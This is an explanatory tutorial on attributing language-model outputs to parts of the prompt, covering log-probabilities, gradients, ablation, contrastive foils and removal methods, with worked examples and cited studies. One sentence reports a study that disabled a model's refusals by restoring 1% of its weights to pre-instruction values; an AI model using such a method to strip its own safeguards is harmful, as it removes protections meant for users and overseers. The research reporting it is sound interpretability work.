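# How to attribute a language model's output to parts of its input

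## What it means to attribute an output to the input

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a language model. Each method scores how much each part of the prompt contributed to a particular piece of the output. A developer might use the scores to find the line of a long prompt that led to a wrong answer. A reader might use them to trace a sentence in a summary back to the passage it came from.

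*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with Gemma, an open model from Google. A developer is building a feature that recommends dishes from a menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a diner's likes and dislikes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. It then describes a new diner, who likes cheese and cannot eat eggs, and gives quiche Lorraine as the dish. The model correctly mentions the eggs in its analysis, but its recommendation is that the quiche is worth trying even though the diner might not like it.

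The developer selects that recommendation, and the tool scores every earlier sentence. The analysis line in the second example, about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions, gets a high score. That line correctly notes that the soup contains onions, but the next line tells the diner to try it, probably because of a copy-and-paste error. The developer corrects the example and runs the prompt again.

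Careful rereading would have turned up the same mistake in a prompt with three short examples. The scores are worth computing when the prompt contains fifty pages of retrieved documents, because rereading would probably miss the mistake there.

### What the model computes

A language model operates on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. "Is this the Krusty Krab?" comes to eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers fixed during training. From the sequence of embeddings it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

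$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Much of the work on attribution instead uses the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which is zero for a token with probability 1 and falls as the token gets less likely. In Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the most likely next token for the Krusty Krab question was "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of roughly 36%.

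To write a whole answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and computes again. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a prompt $X$ is therefore a product, and its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Every generated token becomes input for the tokens after it. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) identifies this as the difference from older classifiers, which had a single output to explain. For generated text, attribution numbers have a definite meaning only after someone specifies which output, which score and which parts of the input they refer to.

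Between the embeddings and the logits lies a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation. At position $i$, a head multiplies the current vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$, two other learned matrices produce a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

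$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{head output at } i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the mixture back to the size of $x_i$. If the scaled matches for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the mixture contains about two thirds of the first value vector. The model adds the outputs of all the heads in the layer to $x_i$, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After one layer, the vector at a position mixes information from several tokens, which is one reason researchers dispute whether a map of attention weights shows which tokens mattered.

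Many attribution methods also need the gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives, for every number in that embedding, the rate at which the logit would change if the number moved slightly:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta$$

If the derivative for one number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Computing these derivatives for all the tokens takes little compute, because it requires only one backward pass through the network. The approximation is only good for small changes, so it doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting a word.

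### An explanation of one output

Formally, we split the input into sources $s_1, \ldots, s_d$, which may be tokens, sentences or whole documents. We then choose a target, which is the piece of output to explain, and a score function for it, such as its log-probability. An attribution method returns one number $\tau_i$ for each source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences as sources and lets the target be any run of tokens in the response, so that a user can ask about one claim in a long answer.

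Researchers call this a local explanation, because it covers one output for one prompt. The scores in the restaurant case are for one recommendation to one diner, so they don't establish how Gemma treats faulty examples in general. The onion soup line might score low for a diner who eats everything.

"Feature attribution" and "input salience" usually mean the same thing as input attribution, and "context attribution" means the version that scores passages supplied along with a question. Two related fields also use the word "attribution" but score different things. Training-data attribution scores the examples the model learned from, and component attribution scores parts of the network, such as attention heads, neurons or weights. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that all three rest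 on the same few techniques. Leaving out one item and measuring the change does work for a sentence, a training example or a neuron, but the findings are of different kinds. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, stopped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from refusing requests by restoring 1% of its weights to their values before instruction training, and scoring the parts of a prompt could not have located those weights.

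### What caused a statement and what supports it

In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that an AI-generated summary from Google falsely identified him as a sex offender. A First Nation north of Halifax had confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. He said the false content came from online articles about another man (Canadian Press, 2025), and he later sued Google (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026).

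On MacIsaac's account, the articles led to the false statement about him but didn't support it, because they were about someone else. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) supplied terms for this difference in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, as a footnote should. Contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to produce it. A search for corroboration would show that the claim about MacIsaac was unsupported, but not where it came from. A contributive method can test his explanation by removing the articles from the model's input and checking whether the false statement becomes much less probable.

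Contribution is always relative to a particular model, whereas a document that corroborates a sentence would do so whichever model wrote it. Worledge and colleagues defined contribution only for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the example in question. ContextCite applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison requires another run without the passage but no retraining.

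A source can also support a statement without contributing to it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation passage stating that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, removing the passage barely changes the output, so its attribution score is close to zero. The paper also compares how each attribution method ranks the sources before and after a model is fine-tuned to hold the same knowledge in its weights. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods tested, where 1 means identical rankings.

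Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithful attribution because they think a passage containing the needed knowledge should keep its score even if that knowledge is also stored elsewhere. That seems too harsh. Fine-tuning gave the model a second way to reach the answer, so the passage mattered less afterwards and its contributive score should fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect their method to credit no part of the context when a statement comes from training. Still, a low score does not mean that a passage is irrelevant, and a system that discards low-scoring passages may lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

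The two notions are useful together because a statement whose main causes do not support it deserves suspicion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's probability of replying "yes" separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better than when it was given the entire context.

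### Faithfulness and plausibility

Users usually see an attribution as a heat map over the prompt, and people are good at finding sense in such maps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper warns about a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning.

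Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show why user studies can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. In it, a tool produces maps that highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would be a false account of what the model used. They conclude that human judgement of explanations shouldn't be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Answer keys are unsuitable for a similar reason, because they encode what the model should have relied on, and a faithful map of a wrong answer ought to look wrong.

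The restaurant case shows how easy it is to confuse the two properties. The map highlighted the analysis, but the developer found and edited a mistake in the recommendation below it. The map looked right because the mistake was next to a dark line. If the new run gives a better answer, that is evidence that the faulty recommendation mattered, but little evidence about whether the highlighted analysis did. Tenney and colleagues describe most such methods as useful heuristics that do not causally predict what the model will do.

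Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, such as deleting the highlighted text and measuring the effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary between tasks and models; it still treats faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already recommended asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be a counterexample.

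### From image maps to generated text

The modern line of work began with image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the gradient of a classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, and drew the result as a saliency map. The maps were good enough to help locate objects in images, although the network had learned only from image labels. In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered up portions of an image to find out which ones the classification depended on. Researchers later applied both ideas to text classifiers, where a heat map could show which words of a film review had pushed the prediction towards "positive". The general-purpose methods LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients followed in 2016 and 2017. Generative models then made the inputs much longer and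 replaced the single label with a text of many tokens. By late 2026, researchers were also studying the amount of computation that attribution requires. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how many model calls it takes to approximate, with a guarantee, the effect of deleting each passage in turn.

Current methods compute their scores in three main ways. The most direct is ablation, which means removing, masking or replacing part of the prompt, running the model again and recording how the score function changes. It needs access only to the model's probabilities, but every ablation requires another run. Gradient methods, and related methods that propagate "relevance" backwards from the output layer by layer, need far fewer runs but full access to the network. The third way is to learn how to use attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang,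 Chuang and Madry, 2025) fits one coefficient to each attention head so that a weighted sum of attention weights predicts the effects of ablations. The fitting requires ablations on a set of training examples, but attributing a new answer then takes only the attention weights that the model computed while writing it.

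## Deciding which output, which score and which parts of the prompt

Suppose a model receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes *Le chien est noir.*, and we want to know which tokens led to "noir". Nguyen uses this example to show how one attribution method can produce three different maps for the same model and answer.

In the first map, every token before "noir" can receive credit, including those the model wrote. Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. In the second map, "Le chien est" stays in the input, but only the prompt can receive credit, and most of the credit goes to "black". The third map also limits credit to the prompt, but its target is the whole translation, so "dog" can receive credit for "chien".

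Each of the three maps correctly answers a different question, but a reader who sees only the coloured words can't tell which.

### Five choices

Nguyen calls a full statement of the question an Attribution Contract. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- the conditioning, or what stays fixed during the attribution
- the output to explain, or target
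- the process by which the model generates text
- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive credit.

The second map keeps "Le chien est" fixed. The model still reads those words at every step, but the method never varies them, so their score is exactly zero. The map therefore shows what the prompt contributed given that the model had already written them. It leaves out any influence the prompt had through those words, such as "dog" leading to the masculine "chien" and so to "noir" instead of "noire".

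The way a model generates text matters most for attribution when the model doesn't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of masked or noisy tokens and fills it in over many steps. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can ask which words of the prompt mattered and at which step the model settled on Paris rather than another capital. The second question doesn't arise for a model that commits to one token at a time. Some left-to-right models route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and for these we also have to decide whether the attribution keeps that routing fixed or lets it change.

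### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen calls one misreading of the first kind of map the "self-attribution fallacy". A developer finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution on the invented token. The attribution gives most of the credit to the words of the summary just before that token and little to the source document. The developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the error and starts adjusting how the model generates text.

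The map doesn't support that conclusion, because the preceding words of a sentence nearly always help to predict the next one and so receive credit whether or not a passage in the document caused the error. To find such a passage, the developer has to keep the summary fixed up to the error and assign credit only to parts of the document.

To measure how much credit is at stake, Nguyen took the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, answered each in at most 16 tokens. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, and the score was the logit of each generated token. With every earlier token eligible, the absolute scores divided as follows:

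| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

The template tokens are the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Much of their share went to the marker at the start of the sequence, which carries no content. If we drop the template tokens and rescale the rest, the model's own text rises to 45% and the question to 39%. Such percentages therefore mean little without a list of the eligible tokens. These figures also come from very short answers, and the model's own text would probably take a larger share in longer ones.

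Nguyen then repeated the attribution with the generated text fixed, which changed how the prompt tokens ranked relative to each other. The new ranking's Spearman correlation with the first was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the two lists of top five prompt tokens overlapped by 0.56 on average. The rankings differ because the first run blanks out the prompt and the generated text together, while the second blanks out only the prompt, so the model's gradients differ along the way. A developer who wants the second map therefore has to run the attribution again, because hiding columns of the first map won't produce it.

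### Logit, log-probability or probability

The choice of score looks like a technicality, since a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. But attribution methods based on gradients use rates of change, and these differ. The log-probability of token $w$ is its logit minus a term that involves the whole vocabulary:

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Differentiating this with respect to the input gives

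$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \, \nabla \log p_w$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Multiplying this difference by the token's probability, $p_w$, gives the gradient of the probability.

The earlier example had a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If strengthening one word of the prompt raises all three logits at a rate of 1, the first token's logit has a gradient of 1, but its log-probability and probability have gradients of zero, because the word doesn't change what the model will write. If strengthening another word lowers only the second token's logit, at a rate of 1, the first token's logit has a gradient of zero, but its log-probability rises at a rate of 0.24 and its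 probability at 0.67 × 0.24, or about 0.16.

Nguyen computed maps for all three scores on the same 120 questions and compared how they ranked the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation was 0.62 between logit and probability, 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. Log-probability and probability have proportional gradients at any single input, so plain gradient maps for the two would rank the tokens identically. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because it averages gradients over many inputs and $p_w$ changes from one to the next, so the probability map gives more weight to the inputs at which $w$ is already likely. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, since Integrated Gradients was inaccurate on this model. If we instead use ablation and remove one source at a time, log-probability and probability must give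 the same ranking.

The raw logit seems the hardest of the three scores to justify, because parts of the prompt get credit for changes that don't affect the model's behaviour. Another advantage of the log-probability is that you can sum it over the tokens of an answer.

A score need not concern any particular token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure a token's influence as

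$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

where $J_t$ contains the derivatives of the model's final hidden vector with respect to the embedding of token $t$, and $v$ is a direction in the space of such vectors. With one choice of $v$ the formula explains the logit of a chosen token. With another it explains changes in the whole distribution over next tokens, and with a third the model's confidence. The whole distribution is a sensible choice when many continuations are acceptable. When Llama 3.2 translated Dante, "mondo" had an obvious equivalent in "world", but for a phrase that means "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind" the model spread its probability over several wordings. The logit of whichever word came first would be an arbitrary target.

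Liu and colleagues also blanked out the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On that test, the two scores that ignore the target beat the best established gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is surprising, because the test measures the target's probability. Their explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Many of the margins were small, but the result suggests we shouldn't assume that the score closest to the wording of the question will rank tokens most accurately.

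### Scoring a whole answer

For a longer target, the usual score is the log-probability of the whole text, which is held fixed. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes this once with the original prompt and once with every source token replaced by a neutral end-of-sequence token. If the answer's log-probability is −40 with the original prompt and −100 with the replacements, the method divides the difference of 60 among the source tokens. Tokens that support the answer get positive scores, and tokens that oppose it get negative scores. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. For a single answer, this rescales the scores without changing their ranking.

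A score for the whole answer mixes many decisions. *Usable XAI* (2024), a survey, reports that attribution scores for different output words are not directly comparable, and that function words such as "the" and "is" often get disproportionately large scores. Adding up the scores for every word can therefore produce a total that mostly reflects the function words. If a date in the third sentence looks doubtful, it is better to compute attribution for the date than for the whole answer.

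Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and score its similarity to the original answer, for instance by comparing embeddings of the two texts. In their experiments, some of these similarity scores gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, but the two kinds of score measure different things. If the model responds to an altered prompt with a good paraphrase, the similarity stays high, although the log-probability of the original wording may have dropped sharply. The similarity score may therefore be better for someone who cares about the content rather than the exact wording.

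### Why this word and not another

At every step a language model selects one token from tens of thousands, and an attribution map for that token combines the reasons for rejecting all the others. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Ordinary maps often score the last word, "from", highest because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit there too. If we ask instead why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" gets credit, and if the alternative is "walking", "stop" gets credit.

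The alternative is called the foil. A contrastive attribution uses the difference between the target's logit and the foil's as its score. With ablation, the score of source $i$ is

$$S_i = \big[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where $t$ is the target, $f$ the foil, and $x_{\neg i}$ the input without source $i$. A gradient method simply takes the gradient of $z_t - z_f$. The term for the whole vocabulary cancels out of $\log p_t - \log p_f$, so it makes no difference here whether we start from logits or log-probabilities.

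Imagine that a model continues "The key to the cabinets now" with "is", and that we ask why it did not write "are". The numbers below are invented:

| Word | Effect on the logit of "is" | Effect on the logit of "are" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| cabinets | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| now | +2 | +2 | 0 |

An ordinary map for "is" would rank "now" second because the word makes a verb more likely. But "now" raises the logits of the singular and plural verbs equally, by 2, so its contrastive score is zero. The score for "cabinets" changes sign because that word pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

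Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which one word decides whether the sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The evidence for "themselves" is "teenagers", and they wrote rules to find the corresponding evidence in 12 types of pair. They then scored each map on how high it ranked the evidence, with 1 meaning that it always came first and 0.5 that it always came second. With ablation, contrastive scoring improved the result from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 for GPT-Neo, a similar open model. The gradient methods improved too. But the sentences are so short that random scores reached 0.58 and 0.59, so even the better maps weren't far above chance. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive maps had no clear advantage. That isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, since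 a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the evidence.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 guesses. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary ablation maps and 64.6% with contrastive ones. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but the share of explanations the students called useful rose much more, from 46.5% to 64.9%.

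Even with a good question, the result depends on the attribution method. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked which tokens led a model to choose a singular or plural verb in 29,000 real sentences. For Llama 3.2 1B, a method that propagates relevance backwards through the network ranked the verb's subject among the top two tokens 88% of the time. Multiplying gradient by input did so 37% of the time, compared with 24% for random scores.

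The foil is obvious in grammar, but for a wrong answer in practice, someone has to find both the token where the answer went wrong and a suitable alternative. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures of small Qwen3 models in four standard benchmarks. Their target was the earliest token at which the answer left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases on which at least two agreed. The foil had to be a highly ranked alternative that led to a correct answer when substituted, and the target's logit had to exceed the foil's by more than 1. All these conditions held for only 17% of the failures on agent tasks, about 20% in coding and in instruction-following, and 41% in mathematics.

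For the failures that did qualify, the results were often informative. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary and forbade commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have been correct. The word "commas" counted against the comma in a larger model's map, but not in the smallest model's. Tan and colleagues judged that the heat map alone was enough to identify the problem in most of the qualifying cases outside mathematics. Because this judgement came from people looking at heat maps, it mainly shows that the maps were plausible. Their ablation result is better evidence of faithfulness, because masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. Most failures never produced a clean pair of tokens, so contrastive attribution is useful only for a minority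 of errors, mainly those that depend on one identifiable word.

### The size of a source

The last choice is how to divide the prompt. Tokens are the smallest units, but the tokenizer sets their boundaries without regard to meaning, so researchers usually combine them. *PromptExp* (2024) adds up token scores to score words, sentences or whole components of a prompt. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages the scores of the pieces of each word and leaves out punctuation. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, average over all the tokens in a sentence.

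Sums and averages can rank the same sentences in opposite orders. If one sentence has 4 tokens that score 0.5 each and another has 20 that score 0.2 each, the sums are 2 and 4, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.2. A sum favours long sentences, especially when the method produces only positive scores. An average can give a long sentence a low score even if a single number in it determined the answer. When signed scores add up to a measured difference, as in DeltaTrace, the sum is the better choice because it is the sentence's share of that difference. But positive and negative scores can cancel, so a sentence with one token at +3 and another at −3 gets a total of zero.

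The sum also doesn't always equal the effect of removing the whole sentence. Suppose a prompt contains the same refund rule twice. Removing both copies changes the answer completely, but removing only one changes nothing because the model can still read the other, so each copy has a leave-one-out score of zero. If we treat the two copies as one source, the score reflects the rule's full effect.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method that scores each part of the context by the information it adds to all the rest, and they regard low scores for repeated material as an advantage. In their example, a traveller hears the same directions from two people, and they say the first should get the credit and the second almost none, but their own mathematics gives both zero. Zero scores are defensible as a measure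 of what could be cut without loss, but a reader could easily conclude that the model had ignored the directions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, while scores for groups of features can succeed.

The best size for a source also depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared words and sentences as sources in 20 simulated conversations. Sentences worked better for two methods that rely on attention weights. Words worked better for a method that repeatedly samples parts of the context, raising the share of true sources found by 0.28 in one of the two datasets. However, using words required so many more runs of the model that the paper used sentences throughout.

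Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid choosing a single unit size by scoring paragraphs or sentences first, then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. They also exclude text whose influence is of no interest, such as the label "Context:" in front of a document, and sometimes the user's question. Working from coarse to fine is a sensible default for long prompts, provided that duplicates are grouped at the start. Otherwise two copies of the decisive passage may both score zero in the first round and never be split.

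### What to write down before computing anything

- The exact tokens to explain and, if the question is why the model preferred one token to another, the foil.
- The score, including whether it is a logit, a probability or a log-probability, and whether it is a sum or an average over tokens.
- Everything that stays fixed, above all the text the model had already generated.
- How the model generates text, and whether each altered prompt leads to a new answer or a new score for the old one.
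- The list of sources, with the tokens that cannot receive credit and any duplicates that count as one.
- The rule for combining token scores into scores for larger sources.

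## Removing parts of the prompt and measuring the change

To find out whether a sentence in a prompt affected the output, we can remove it and run the model again. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods do some version of this. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which model behaviour they measure, and how they combine the measurements into one score per part. The target and the score function determine what to measure. The other two choices get less attention, although either can change which sentence gets the highest score.

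### One source at a time

The simplest score is the leave-one-out score:

$$\tau_i = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})$$

Here $f$ is the score function, usually the log-probability of the answer, $x$ is the full prompt, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without source $i$. The procedure is short:

1. Generate the answer once and keep its text.
2. Append the answer to the full prompt, run the model over both, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
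3. Remove one source, append the same answer, and compute the sum again.
4. Subtract the new sum from the original one, put the source back, and repeat with the next source.

Because the answer is fixed, the model can score all the answer's tokens in a single run. A prompt with 20 sources therefore takes 21 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each source removed.

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −4 given a prompt of three sentences. The log-probability falls to −10 without the first sentence, falls to −4.5 without the second, and rises to −3 without the third. Subtracting each of these from −4 gives the sentences scores of 6, 0.5 and −1. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the first sentence makes the answer about 400 times as likely, while the third makes it less likely.

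Negative scores help find the causes of mistakes. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words from film reviews and measured how a classifier's log-probability for the correct label changed. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped the model recognise the sentence as strong praise.

### What to put in the gap

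A language model has no setting that marks a word as absent, so every removal method gives it a different input. For example, we might want a score for "Mondays" in the prompt "The museum closes on Mondays. On which day does it close?"

| Removal | What the model reads | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The museum closes on." | The effect of writing the word at all |
| Placeholder | "The museum closes on ___." | The effect of the word compared with a visible gap |
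| Attention masking | The original text, but no other token can read "Mondays" | The effect of reading the word, with all positions unchanged |
| Replacement | "The museum closes on Sundays." | The effect of this word rather than another plausible one |
| Averaging | Every word that could stand there, weighted by its probability | The effect of knowing the word rather than guessing it |

Deletion works well for documents and most sentences, because the remaining prompt could still have been written by a person. It works badly for single words, because it can leave broken English such as "The museum closes on." The model might then point out that a word is missing, and the score would mix the effect of losing the information with the model's reaction to the broken sentence. Deleting a sentence can cause similar trouble if the next one begins with "She" and only the deleted sentence said who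 she was.

A placeholder keeps the prompt the same length, but it works only if the model treats it as missing text. Some models learn a special mask token in training, but most generative models don't. One earlier method fine-tuned the model to accept blanks. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) objects that the resulting explanations might describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Ordinary text such as "[redacted]" requires no fine-tuning, but it has a meaning of its own, and a model could reasonably treat it as a sign that someone was hiding the day.

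Attention masking blocks a token inside the network, so it leaves no broken sentence in the text. At each attention head, we set the attention score between the current token and the masked one to minus infinity before the softmax. Masking the first of three positions with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The mask has to apply in every layer and to every later token, including those in the prompt. If it applies only to the answer's tokens, information from "Mondays" can still reach them through later prompt tokens that attended to it, and the attribution score measures only the effect of direct attention. Masking creates gaps in attention that don't occur with ordinary training text, and it requires full access to the model.

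Replacement keeps the text fluent. Zhao and Shan's method, ReAGent, starts with random scores and then repeats a simple step. It picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to fill in missing words, and measures how far the target's probability falls. If it falls by $\Delta p$, the replaced tokens gain and all the others lose

$$\log \frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$$

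If replacing some tokens lowers the target's probability by 0.4, ReAGent raises those tokens' scores by 0.85. It repeats this process until the target stays among the model's three most likely next tokens when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced. A final softmax makes every score positive, so ReAGent cannot show that a token made the target less likely.

Zhao and Shan found ReAGent more faithful than seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The result depends on how the replacement tokens are chosen, since two other ways of choosing them did poorly. RoBERTa may also replace a word with the same word if the surrounding text makes it obvious, in which case the method hasn't removed anything.

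You can also choose the replacements by hand. Mindful Modeler describes swapping one place name for others. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the score then measures the effect of naming this place rather than another and excludes any effect that all place names share.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a particular replacement. Their score for the token at position $i$ is

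$$A_i = \log \frac{p(Y \mid x)}{\sum_w B(w)\, p(Y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

where $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at position $i$, and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, so they get $B(w)$ from Bayes' rule:

$$B(w) \propto p(w \mid \text{text before}) \times p(\text{text after} \mid \text{text before}, w)$$

Suppose the answer "Monday" has a probability of 0.8 when the prompt contains "Mondays" and 0.01 when any other word takes its place. If the rest of the prompt makes "Mondays" 20% likely, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168, and the score is log(0.8/0.168), or about 1.56. If "Mondays" were part of a set phrase and 95% likely, the score would be only about 0.05. A score near zero can therefore mean that the token was easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, even if the model used it.

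A negative score means that the likely alternatives would, on average, have made the answer more probable. One test prompt contained a "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and asked when it was launched. A small Llama model gave the right year in a garbled reply. The tokenizer had split "Passage" in two, and "age" had a negative score because the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". The reply became coherent when Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", and "Passentence" worked just as well.

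Of the five methods, averaging departs least from text to which the model assigns high probability. But it takes a lot of compute, because the exact formula has a term for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on only seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. For most purposes, deleting whole sentences and replacing single words seems sensible. If the decision matters, it is worth trying two kinds of removal and being suspicious of any source whose rank differs between them.

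### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model can behave badly on the fragments that deletion produces. They repeatedly removed the least important word, rather than the most important one, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. This should have left the words that mattered, but the remaining words often made little sense to people as a basis for the prediction.

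In one example, a reading-comprehension model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph that contained the answer. The procedure reduced the question to the single word "did", but the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced questions in this dataset averaged 2.3 words. People scored about 32 out of 100 on them, compared with 81 on the full questions. When people compared the reduced questions directly with questions shortened by random deletion, they showed hardly any preference for the reduced ones.

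Another paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised for the Super Bowl. The question was about the Broncos, but "Broncos" was the first word the procedure removed. The question no longer had a definite answer, yet the model's confidence stayed the same. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Broncos" a low score, which Feng and colleagues defend as correct because the model's prediction did not rely on the word. They attribute the problem to the model, which had never learned to lower its confidence on inputs that make no sense.

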